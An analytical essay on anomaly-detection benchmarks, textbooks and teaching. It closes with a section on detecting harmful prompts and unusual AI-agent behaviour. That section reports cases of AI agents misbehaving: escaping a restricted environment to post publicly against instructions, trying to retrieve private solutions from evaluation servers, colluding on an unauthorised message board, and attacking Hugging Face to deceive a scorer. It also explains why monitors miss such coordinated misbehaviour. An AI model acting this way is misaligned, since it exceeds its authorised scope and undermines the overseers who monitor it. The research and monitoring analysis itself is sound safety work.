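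Some of this is unsurprising, because the researchers generated each type of anomaly from a definition that suits certain methods. The comparison with methods that use labels is more informative. No such method did better than LOF on local anomalies, even when half of the anomalies were labelled. Clustered anomalies were the exception, because a few labelled examples show what the rest of the cluster looks like. Knowing the type of anomaly can therefore be more useful than having labelled examples, but in both cases the analyst supplies information about the anomalies.

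*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) questions whether ADBench can distinguish good detectors from bad ones. The paper tests a deliberately crude rule called Quantiles, which scores a record by the share of its features that lie below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. Quantiles ranked second of five methods on ADBench, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, the OC-SVM and a newer deep method, though the differences were not statistically significant.

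The rule cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the point's coordinates is ordinary. It would also miss the nine-year-old with an old-age pension. The result suggests that many anomalies in ADBench are records with extreme values. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) had already compared detectors with a trivial rule.

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *MacrOData* by examining why three apparently different methods did so well on ADBench. The first was the old nearest-neighbour method. The second was based on diffusion models, and one version of it ranks records exactly by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. The third, *FoMo-0D*, was trained on artificial outliers made by increasing the variance of Gaussian data. All three suit outliers that resemble Gaussian noise and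 stand out in many features at once, so Ding and colleagues infer that ADBench mostly contains outliers of this kind.

Their own collection has 2,446 data sets and uses all three ways of creating anomalies. To build 790 of the data sets, they searched hundreds of millions of tables from the web for columns with values such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect", and checked the candidates by hand. In another 856, the largest class in a table counts as normal and a sample of the other classes counts as anomalies. The remaining 800 are artificial.

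All fourteen detectors tested learned only from normal records. OutFormer, a foundation model for tables that needs no training on the user's data, had the best average rank, 4.8 out of 14, and was significantly better than every other method. EGMM, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, was second at 4.9. LOF averaged 6.2, and most deep methods did worse.

These results favour general detectors more than ADBench's did. They also show why finding no significant differences between detectors on 57 data sets did not mean that the detectors were equally good. However, OutFormer's win rate against the other methods was 69%, so another detector often did better on a given table. The scoring also averaged over several settings, which may have put the deep methods at a disadvantage. A user could get better results by tuning them, but would usually need labelled anomalies to do so.

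The collection also leaves out tables in which the anomalies look just like normal records, and the careful thief's payments might be in one of those. Ding and colleagues kept a data set only if a classifier with access to the labels could separate the anomalies from the rest with an AUC of at least 60%. This is sensible for a benchmark, since nobody can learn much from a test that every method fails.

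Labels still help the newer models. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that foundation models for tables generally outperform methods designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies, by a margin that grows with the number of labels. Ding and colleagues likewise found that supervised methods performed far better than unsupervised ones on their data.

Röchner and colleagues propose comparing detectors within "scenarios" instead of looking for an overall winner. A scenario is a group of applications with similar requirements, such as the type of anomaly, the time available and the consequences of errors. Card fraud and network intrusion could share one, because in both cases an adversary hides the anomalies and every investigation costs money. They criticise *MacrOData* for including little about such requirements in its descriptions of data sets. Their proposal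 is close to the 2009 survey's view that the application is the deciding factor, but it means a result from a bank could also apply to a network operator.

### One line of code

Benchmarks for time series, such as hourly readings from a server, have had even worse problems. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion. They examined collections from Yahoo, NASA and others, on which researchers had tested elaborate deep networks, and tried to solve them with a single line of code. Their main rule raises an alarm at time t if

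|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u·m + c·s + b,

where m and s are the moving average and standard deviation of recent changes, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. In the series 20, 21, 20, 22, 21, 60, 21, the changes are 1, 1, 2, 1, 39 and 39, so setting u and c to 0 and b to 10 is enough to find the spike.

This rule and a variant that takes account of the direction of the change solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1%. For more than half of the 367, choosing a suitable value of b was enough. Because the constants were chosen separately for each series, using labels that a real user would not have, the experiment does not show that one simple detector would have worked on all of Yahoo's data. It still shows that a high score on these series is weak evidence for a complicated detector.

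Wu and Keogh also found labels that were hard to defend. In one series, part of a stretch of constant values is labelled "anomaly" and the rest "normal". In another, only one of two almost identical sudden drops is labelled an anomaly. They concede that whoever labelled the data may have known something that isn't in the series. If so, a detector given only the series cannot be expected to reproduce the labels.

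They also complain that more than half of the test data in some NASA series is anomalous, which makes the task closer to ordinary classification. They add that anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, because many machines run until they fail, and that a detector could exploit this.

Wu and Keogh proposed testing detectors on time series that each contain exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to output the most likely location, so its score is the percentage of series it gets right. They published a collection of such series, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive.

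Later researchers accepted much of the criticism but not this remedy. *PaAno* (2026) lists the restriction to a single anomaly among the unrealistic assumptions of common benchmarks, and uses TSB-AD, a newer benchmark with corrected labels and more realistic patterns. The objection has some force, because a test that guarantees exactly one anomaly never requires a detector to recognize a healthy machine. Such a test doesn't measure false alarms, which were the main problem for the bank with a million payments a day. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that their test ignores these errors and say that researchers should measure them separately.

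*PaAno* also rejects a scoring convention called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point within it. A detector that flags 5% of points at random has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one point in a stretch of 100, and would then get credit for all 100.

### Harder photographs

By 2025, detectors had improved so much on MVTec-AD that the benchmark could no longer separate the best ones. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) that leading models often differed by less than one percentage point in how well they located defects. Their new dataset has eight product categories, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) describes some of its difficulties, including transparent objects, overlapping walnuts and bits of plastic in rice that cover less than 0.1% of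 the image. One earlier detector's score for locating defects fell by about half when the lighting varied.

In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained INP-Former, a recent detector, on both collections. It summarises the normal parts of each image as a few "prototypes" and uses them to reconstruct the image's features. Its AUC for telling defective products from sound ones was 99.7% on the original MVTec-AD, but only 63.4% on the new collection.

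Using one prototype instead of the original developers' default of six lowers the AUC on the old collection from 99.7% to 98.4%, but raises it on the new one from 63.4% to 65.8%. One prototype also located defects better on test images whose labels the organisers keep secret. Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences uncertain but not the large drop between collections. Some of that drop may come from shrinking the images to 392 pixels across. The originals are up to 4,224 pixels across, and a defect ten pixels wide in the largest would shrink to less than one pixel.

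A smaller change can also affect the results. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the original MVTec products and defects but replaced the plain backgrounds with random textures. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. The original scores had therefore depended partly on the plain backgrounds.

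Newer collections vary the conditions more systematically. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents 119,880 images taken from twelve viewpoints under ten kinds of lighting. The dataset's makers count a change in lighting as normal, so the images test whether a detector can ignore it. A factory that needs to know when a lamp fails would need a detector that reports the change.

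### What normal data alone can teach

Experiments can show that existing detectors fail on some anomalies, but not whether a better one could succeed on all of them. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) approach this question mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a model has to recognise inputs from outside its training distribution, such as photographs of a class it has never seen. Roughly, the task is learnable if a method with enough training data can get as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. Fang and colleagues find a condition that learnable tasks must meet, and prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

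This can happen with the machine whose fault moved the centre of its readings from 0 to 3, if the fault might instead move it to −3. If the fault raises the readings, the best rule is to flag everything above 1.5, with false alarm and miss rates of 6.7% each. If the fault lowers them, this rule misses almost every faulty reading. Flagging readings above 1.73 or below −1.73 works for both faults, but the false alarm and miss rates then average 9.3%.

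The normal readings are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the engineer choose the better rule. Knowing the direction of the fault would remove the extra errors.

The result depends on the strict assumptions that the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs and that the method must come close to the best detector for every possibility in the setting. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. An engineer who knows that faults always raise the reading avoids the problem, because this knowledge rules out half of the possibilities. Someone who accepts an error rate of 9.3% also avoids it.

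Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection often works reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability.

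For example, suppose normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a gap, and all anomalies fall in the gap. With 1,000 readings, a gap 0.1 wide is obvious, but one 0.0001 wide looks like the ordinary space between neighbouring readings. Any particular gap can be found with enough readings, but the number needed grows without limit as the gap narrows, so the task is not uniformly learnable. An engineer who doesn't know how narrow the gap might be can't tell whether they have enough readings.

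## How the two texts work in teaching

An engineer searching for a gap in normal readings has to decide how narrow a gap can be and still matter. Beginners can easily overlook such decisions, because a program produces anomaly scores even if nobody has thought about these choices. Both texts can help students notice them. Chandola and colleagues ask the same questions about one family of methods after another, while Ruff and colleagues fit most methods into one formula and change its parts.

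### A template for every family

For each of their six families, Chandola and colleagues state an assumption about the data, describe a basic technique that relies on it, and present other techniques as variants. They then give the family's strengths and weaknesses and discuss how much computation it requires. They consider the assumptions critical for knowing when a family will find anomalies and when it will fail.

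At its best, this template gives students questions to ask about any method. Isolation Forest, for example, assumes that anomalies are few and different, so that random cuts separate them quickly. The method is therefore weaker when anomalies resemble each other. Ten similar anomalies take extra cuts to separate, so each one looks more normal than it would alone.

Students may remember the list of families and forget the assumptions. Lecture 14 of CS 5323, a 2017 computer security course, shows how this can happen. The course's web folder holds a copy of the 2009 survey, and the slides show a tree of methods from the authors' earlier technical report at least eight times. For clustering, the slides combine assumptions that the survey treats separately into a single "key assumption": normal records belong to large, dense clusters, and anomalies belong to very small ones or to none.

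The slides also compress the survey's six reasons why detection is hard into seven short lines. The line about the notion of an outlier differing between applications matters most to anyone asking what an anomaly is, but it looks no more important than the line about noise. The lecturer may have explained all this aloud.

The names of the families also vary more than a list suggests, as two courses from 2026 show. One is the University of Bucharest's anomaly detection course, which began on 7 October. The other, *Data Analysis and Knowledge Discovery* at Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania, includes a lecture by Limboi (2026).

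| Method | Chandola and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues | Bucharest | Limboi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* nearest neighbours | nearest-neighbour | distance-based | density-based | distance-based |
| SVDD (smallest sphere) | classification | one-class classification | distance-based | not taught |

None of these labels is wrong, since the distance to the *k*th neighbour is also a rough measure of density, and SVDD measures the distance from a centre. But a student who has learned only the labels will be confused when the next course uses different ones, even though the assumption that anomalies have no close neighbours is the same under any label.

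### One formula and two moons

Ruff and colleagues use a running example called *Big Moon, Small Moon*, a set of 1,000 points scattered around two crescent-shaped curves, one large and one small. They generated the points, so they know the true distribution of normal points, and they assume that anomalies are equally likely anywhere off the curves. They show nine models of these data, one for each combination of method (density, boundary or reconstruction) and feature type (raw, kernel or neural).

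Because the data stay the same, a student can see what each model contributes. A Gaussian's boundary is always an ellipse, so it encloses some of the empty space around the moons. Kernel density estimation can follow the moons' shape, but it uses the same kernel width for both and tends to fit them too loosely. RealNVP, a normalising flow, is the most flexible of the three density models, but its design produces one connected region that joins the moons across the gap.

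This is the best case for teaching with a formula, since students can change one part and watch the normal region change. But they may think the model is the only thing to choose. All nine pictures treat both moons as normal. If a teacher says that the small moon is a batch of faulty products, the students have to redraw every boundary, although no point has moved.

The moons example also makes it easy to overlook a difficulty with the formula, which compares a density with a threshold. A distribution that lies entirely on two curves has no density per unit of area, because a curve has no area. The observed points have one only because Ruff and colleagues added random noise around the curves. The review states the assumption that a density exists, but a reader can easily miss it. A student who tries to apply the definition to the noise-free moons will discover that it's required.

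Calling the normal law a "ground truth" may also suggest that it exists independently of anyone's choices and only has to be estimated. *Anomaly Review* (Lee, 2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, opens with almost the same formula and then lists the normal and anomaly distributions as unknown. That warning is useful but incomplete, because more data can help estimate an unknown distribution but cannot settle whether patients with subnormal thyroid function should count as normal.

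The review's two worked cases, on thyroid records and photographs of wood, bring the student closer to such decisions. They include four boxed pieces of advice: assess the risks of both kinds of error, put features on similar scales, examine the reasons for a model's predictions, and use those reasons to improve the model. The text adds practical details, such as calculating the scaling from the training data alone and applying it to all the data.

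The review suggests three remedies for a detector that responds to the wrong feature, as the wood detector did with the grain. The analyst can change the model, combine several detectors, or add examples that break the misleading connection, such as good boards with stripes and defective boards without them. The analyst then examines the explanations again and repeats the process if necessary.

This is more practical than a list of strengths and weaknesses, partly because Ruff and colleagues show a poor first result before correcting it. However, none of the four boxes includes the question of who decided which patients or boards counted as anomalous. A teacher could add a fifth box for that question, and it should come first.

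### What each text requires and omits

The survey is easier for a student with little mathematics. A student who understands averages, standard deviations, distances and some probability can follow most of the basic techniques, although principal component analysis also requires some linear algebra.

The review's formal definition uses probability densities and Lebesgue measure, which generalises length, area and volume. Later sections use eigenvectors, determinants, expected values and kernel feature spaces. The prerequisites for the Bucharest course are similar and include textbooks on matrix computations and the mathematics of machine learning. A student without this background can still follow most of the thyroid case, whose only important formula gives the similarity between two records.

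The survey predates modern deep learning, so students can't learn from it how a large network learns features from images or text. Courses built on the survey can have the same gap. For example, the neural network for reconstructing data in Lecture 14 has four layers and comes from a 2002 paper.

The review by Ruff and colleagues is less useful to a student who wants to know about a particular application. It lists more than a dozen applications in one paragraph, with references but little explanation. Chandola and colleagues cover seven areas, including fraud, medicine and sensor networks, and discuss what counts as an anomaly in each. They also discuss how much computation each family of methods needs, while Ruff and colleagues mostly treat computation as a general challenge.

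Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that their view is "slightly biased", and this affects how much space each method gets. One-class methods, which are close to their own research, have a long section, while nearest-neighbour methods and Isolation Forest share a short one. Both 2026 courses teach nearest neighbours and Isolation Forest, and LOF, a nearest-neighbour method, did better than most deep methods in Ding and colleagues' large comparison on tabular data. A student who relied on the review alone might underestimate these methods.

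### What courses assign

The review was also one of three key references for a tutorial at PAKDD (2023), a data mining conference, along with another review of deep methods and Aggarwal's textbook *Outlier Analysis*. The tutorial covered shallow methods first and then deep ones, with code demonstrations for both.

Several more recent courses rely on textbooks instead. The course in Bucharest uses *Outlier Analysis* as its main reference. Its opening slides list neither the survey nor the review as references, although students also read research papers. George Mason University's *CS-584 Syllabus* (2025) gives outlier detection one week and assigns a textbook chapter. The University of Regina's *CS465* (2025), a general data-mining course, covers outlier detection and uses another textbook by Aggarwal. An undated syllabus from National Tsing Hua University assigns a 2017 textbook and unnamed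 recent papers, and moves from traditional methods to deep learning.

These few courses are too small a sample to show how common either text is in teaching. At least one full course on anomaly detection lists neither text as a reference.

Such a student may still learn ideas from both texts. Limboi teaches point, contextual and collective anomalies without naming the survey. Lee uses a density threshold like the review's, but applies "semi-supervised" to learning from normal data alone. This is the 2009 survey's usage, which Ruff and colleagues found confusing.

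Limboi's lecture also shows how an assumption can turn into a definition. It tells students that they must define "normal" before they can detect anything abnormal, and gives the example of a €5,000 purchase that is normal for a chief executive but not for a junior employee. The next slide defines anomalies as points that belong to no cluster, which in the survey is only one assumption of one family of methods. But the lecture's example of a collective anomaly, 100 small transfers to one account within an hour, could easily form a cluster.

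The lecture's group exercise is better at making students choose. They imagine working for a telecom company whose network generates 10 million events an hour, and have to detect a flood of connections to one target, unusually large data transfers at odd hours, and a computer that quickly tries many ports. For each, they choose the type of anomaly, the method and the features. A teacher could also ask them to set an alarm threshold, because even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour if nearly all the events were normal.

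In Bucharest, 60% of the grade depends on a research paper that each student chooses, implements, tests and presents. Implementing the paper should reveal choices that are easy to miss when reading it, because the program won't run until the student has made them all.

Syllabuses and slides record what teachers planned, so they don't show what students learned. To compare how well students learn from the two texts, a teacher could give each text to a different group and then ask both groups to predict which points a detector will flag after one of its assumptions changes.

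### A reading order

Most beginners should start with the survey, because it needs less mathematics and makes them think about what an analyst wants to find. The formula is then less likely to look like a complete answer. One possible order is:

1. The survey's introduction and its three types of anomaly, followed by its discussion of an application the student knows.
2. Its statistical and nearest-neighbour families. Students should write down each assumption and guess the weaknesses before reading about them.
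3. The review's formal definition and its discussion of the anomaly distribution, with a note of everything the analyst has to supply.
4. The thyroid and wood cases.
5. The moon pictures and the table of methods, once the student knows some linear algebra.
6. Le Lan and Dinh's paper on density, which explains why the choice of scale matters even with a perfect model.

Students who know probability theory could start with the review, but should do the second exercise below before reaching its table of methods. Anyone interested in detectors built on foundation models will also need newer sources.

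### Three exercises

In the first exercise, a student changes the assumption. The student receives nine payments, of $10, $11, $12, $13, $14, $20, $30, $31 and $32, and scores each by the distance to its nearest neighbour. The $20 payment scores 6 and the others score 1. The student then uses the distance to the third-nearest neighbour instead. Now $32 ranks first with 12, followed by $31 with 11 and $30 with 10, while $20 drops to fourth with 8.

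The first score assumes that anomalies occur alone, while the second can also find a group of three. The student should decide which score is more useful if the three largest payments come from a gang, and which is more useful if they are the customer's regular train fares.

The second exercise changes the representation of the data. Five vans each drive 60 kilometres, and the student flags the trip furthest from the median, first by time and then by average speed.

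| Trip | Minutes | Distance from median | km/h | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| E | 100 | 40 | 36 | 24 |

The student flags trip E when comparing times and trip A when comparing speeds. Converting minutes to speed loses no information, just as recording X² instead of X lost none. A manager looking for late deliveries would prefer to flag trip E, while one looking for dangerous driving would prefer to flag trip A.

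The third exercise changes the threshold, using an example from Limboi's lecture. The exam scores are 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 30, with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20. The lecture gives a cut-off of three standard deviations and then calls the score of 30 an anomaly, although it is only 2.25 standard deviations from the mean. Students can apply several thresholds and compare the results:

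| Flag scores at least this many standard deviations from the mean | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 and 95 |

They can then replace the 30 with a 0 and find that even the 0 is only about 2.4 standard deviations from the new mean. An extreme score increases the standard deviation, so none of *n* scores can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the mean. For seven scores the limit is about 2.45, so no score can reach a threshold of 3.

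If students calculate the mean and standard deviation from the other six scores, the score of 30 is about 6.1 standard deviations below the mean, and even a threshold of 3 flags it. They still have to decide whether they want the lowest threshold to flag the 95. A teacher looking for pupils who need help has no use for that flag, but one who suspects that somebody saw the questions in advance might want to check.

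## Flagging unusual inputs and behaviour in advanced AI systems

A teacher can compare seven exam scores with one another because all the pupils sat the same exam. The developers of a large language model, a program trained on much of the web to produce text, have no such obvious group for comparison, because people ask the same model for recipes, legal advice, love poems and computer code.

The problem is easier when a model has only one task. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents an OOD detector for text, gives the example of a model that summarises news articles and receives a recipe. The recipe is out of distribution, and the system can show the user a message that no summary is available. The same recipe would be an ordinary input for a general-purpose chatbot.

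Developers of a chatbot could use its training data as the standard for what is normal. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that even the largest models are still limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases. This standard may therefore help find questions the model will answer badly. It is less useful for finding harmful requests, because training data from the web contains plenty of insults, scams and malicious code.

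If normal means what users usually ask, a tax question in Welsh stands out and a common scam request does not. Developers who want the opposite result can collect requests they consider acceptable and treat anything far from them as suspicious, but this puts their judgement about harm into the normal law.

### Prompts far from a safe collection

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that defenders who list harmful requests will always lag behind attackers, who only have to find something missing from the list. They instead trained a detector only on harmless prompts (the messages that users send to a model), using about 40,000 from three public collections.

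Three existing neural networks turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Harmless prompts are distributed like the readings of the hundred sensors. In an embedding with 1,024 numbers, 90% of them lay in a hollow shell around the mean.

The detector describes each new prompt with four numbers for each of three embeddings. Two indicate whether the prompt falls inside any of the small neighbourhoods around the reference prompts, and how many it falls inside. The other two are based on a neighbourhood around the new prompt that extends to its *k*th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. They indicate whether this neighbourhood contains any reference prompts, and give the share of reference prompts it contains. A Gaussian mixture or an OC-SVM, fitted to the twelve numbers for harmless prompts, produces the anomaly score.

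Changing the representation makes a large difference. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to one of the embeddings had an AUC of 27%, much worse than guessing. A mixture fitted to the twelve numbers had an AUC of 97%, though it also used two more embeddings.

The next table gives false alarm rates at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful examples. The last column shows the lowest rate among the existing safety models and commercial services compared, which look for known kinds of harm.

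| Harmful examples | *Trust The Typical*, OC-SVM version | Best existing system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The new detector does better on the first three tests and worse on the others. Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement over the best existing system, but they compare their detector with a model with a false alarm rate of 75.2%. The improvement is about 26-fold when measured against the 51.7% rate in the table.

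Even that may be weak evidence that detectors recognise harm. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones came from the researchers' own collection of instructions and questions. OffensEval consists of posts from Twitter, so a detector could do well on it by distinguishing tweets from instructions and questions. A fairer test would compare harmful tweets with harmless ones.

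The same doubt applies to other languages. The OC-SVM version had an AUC of about 98% on toxic text in each of fourteen languages, although its training prompts were in English. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a similar geometric trace in every language. But if the harmless test prompts were in English too, a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also score well. The AUC doesn't show whether the detector would flag a harmless Japanese prompt, such as a request for a recipe.

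OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look risky, tests this question more directly. On this benchmark, the OC-SVM version had a false alarm rate of 25.2% and the Gaussian mixture version 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise specific harms.

The results may also depend on how common harmful prompts are in the test. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 prompts with *k* = 5. If many of them are similar harmful requests, the neighbourhood around each one stays small and may contain no reference prompts, which looks anomalous. If only one is harmful, its neighbourhood must grow to include five harmless test prompts, or about 0.5% of them. It will then also include about 0.5% of the reference prompts, as a harmless prompt's neighbourhood would.

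Two of the four numbers would therefore stop being useful when harmful prompts are rare. This follows from the definitions, but no experiment in the paper's main results tests it. The two numbers based on the reference prompts' neighbourhoods would still work. But developers who expect one harmful prompt in 100,000 should test the detector at about that rate before relying on it.

### The objection that these methods answer another question

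Many OOD methods need no separate reference collection because they use a trained model's uncertainty, or the distance between its internal features for an input and those for its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may rely on features that an aeroplane shares with one of them, and so label the aeroplane as that animal with high confidence.

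One experiment showed how features can fail. A network was trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on photographs of dogs. Its training had not required any features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector based on distance in the network's feature space had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A classifier can be confident about unfamiliar inputs and uncertain about familiar ones, so its uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an anomaly. Photographs that show several objects make a classifier uncertain even when they come from its training distribution, because more than one label is correct. Separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones gave an AUC of only about 60%.

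The opposite failure appeared in a test on text. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. But a threshold that accepted 95% of those pairs as familiar also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another.

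How serious this is depends on what the alarm is for. SNLI, the first of the two collections, uses the same task with different sentences, so an alarm adds little if the model answers those correctly. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction. A hospital may prefer a model that handles images from a new scanner to one that flags them all.

They also tried adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network was then good at assigning bottles and cans to this class, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Performance improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unusual inputs fell more than five percentage points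 short of a perfect AUC on a difficult test.

Ganguly and colleagues avoid part of this objection because their embeddings come from networks built to represent the meaning of text in general, not from a classifier with a few fixed labels. The rest still applies, because a prompt's distance from a collection of safe prompts does not measure how probable that prompt would be if its sender meant harm, and Li and colleagues argue that a proper detector needs both quantities.

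Researchers also disagree about whether further training on a particular task helps OOD detection. The survey of foundation models reports a study of the LLaMA models in which such training improved detection. Ganguly and colleagues cite other work in which it broke up the clusters of familiar inputs, so that unfamiliar inputs fell between the fragments and were hard to distinguish.

OOD scores can be useful for finding unreliable answers as well as unusual inputs, since a user who wants to know whether an answer is reliable may not care whether the question was unusual. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each next word or word fragment as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the labels. They adapt OOD scores to look for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts,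 and report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks.

### Three kinds of anomaly in an agent's log

A model that only answers questions leaves a record of text, but an AI agent also takes actions, such as running programs, editing files and sending emails, and may take thousands in one session. Its log is a sequence of events like those in the 2009 survey's section on computer security, and all three of the survey's types of anomaly occur in it.

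OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives real cases of each from the company's internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model did things that tests before its release to staff had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it while improving the safeguards.

In one session, after many of its programs had frozen, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. This is a point anomaly, since the command would look alarming in almost any log. A team can catch such cases with a list of forbidden commands, without having to estimate how often they occur.

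A contextual anomaly occurred in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told an AI model working on the contest to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. When the model found an improvement, it followed the contest's instructions to entrants instead and published its work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

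For most entrants, posting on GitHub was the right thing to do. A detector given only the log of actions, or one that compared the model with other entrants, would have had no basis for flagging the model's post. Similarly, an email to a supplier is routine if the user asked for a price, but a breach if the user asked for a confidential summary. The instruction determines whether the action is anomalous, as the date does in the example of the Christmas shopper.

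However, this context is harder to record than a date, because the model had two contradictory sets of instructions and somebody has to decide which one defines the authorised scope. OpenAI treats its own instruction as binding, as most employers would, but a detector cannot infer this from the frequency of past actions.

The model also spent an hour finding a way to post outside its restricted environment, whereas earlier models gave up. An analyst comparing it against the earlier models' logs would probably have flagged that hour. They would also have flagged a lot of useful work, because OpenAI had built the new model to be persistent.

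A collective anomaly is even harder to detect. In another case, the model identified that other systems had submitted successful solutions to a problem, that these were private, and that it might recover them from the evaluation servers. OpenAI observes that each step in such a case can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Checking every action separately also makes false alarms likely in long sessions. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one ordinary action in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a session of 1,000 ordinary actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% in much longer sessions.

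Looking for rare combinations only partly solves this. Suppose agents read customer files in one session in 5, compress files in one in 10 and upload something to an outside address in one in 20. If the three steps were unrelated, they would occur together in one session in 1,000, so this suspicious-looking combination would appear about 1,000 times in a million sessions by chance. In practice it would appear more often, because backup jobs routinely do all three.

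### When most of the group joins in

Comparing an agent with its peers works only if most of the peers behave well. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the break-in. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

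OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found an unauthorised message board that one of them had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

Whether joining the attack was unusual depends on the comparison group. METR does not give the exact number of agents launched, so the figure of 30,000 in the first row of the table is an assumption.

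| Comparison group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the experiments | 30,000 (assumed) | about 2% |
| Agents that used the board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

A detector that assumed misbehaviour is rare and compared agents on the board with one another would have had the wrong baseline. It might have flagged the few of the 533 agents that stayed out of the attack. This is an inference from METR's counts, since the investigators did not test any anomaly detectors.

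A baseline updated with recent activity would have had the same problem. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. The board was part of a software store from which the agents could install packages. METR estimates that more than 90% of the other entries in that part of the store came from agents trying to cheat, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A detector trained on those entries without labels would have treated cheating as normal.

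Going further back for reference data might not have helped either. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A clean reference would have required earlier runs that somebody had checked.

This problem is probably more common with AI agents than with bank customers. Customers mostly act for their own reasons, but METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents in the attack to a single research model. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many of the agents had also received impossible tasks. Copies of one model that face the same obstacle are likely to respond alike, so they can misbehave at the same time.

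The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues works on batches, so it suits this case better than a test of single sessions. An analyst could compare the sessions in one experiment with those in a trusted earlier one, and would see that far more of the later sessions contained messages between agents. The comparison would show that something had changed, but not which agents to stop.

A rule would have been simpler than anomaly detection. The agents were not supposed to contact each other, so the first message already broke the terms of the experiment, no matter how many agents later did the same. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway.

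### Unusual or harmful

The main argument for flagging unusual inputs and behaviour is that a specific rule, such as one against contact between agents, works only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. Ganguly and colleagues make this argument about prompts. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports it for agents, since none of the company's existing tests had captured the failures. The company concluded in its post that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

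Critics reply that most unusual behaviour is harmless and some harmful behaviour is common. They prefer to specify the harms, collect or create examples, and train a detector for each harm. Computer security researchers have had this dispute for much longer. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why operators of real networks rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors, although researchers had published many.

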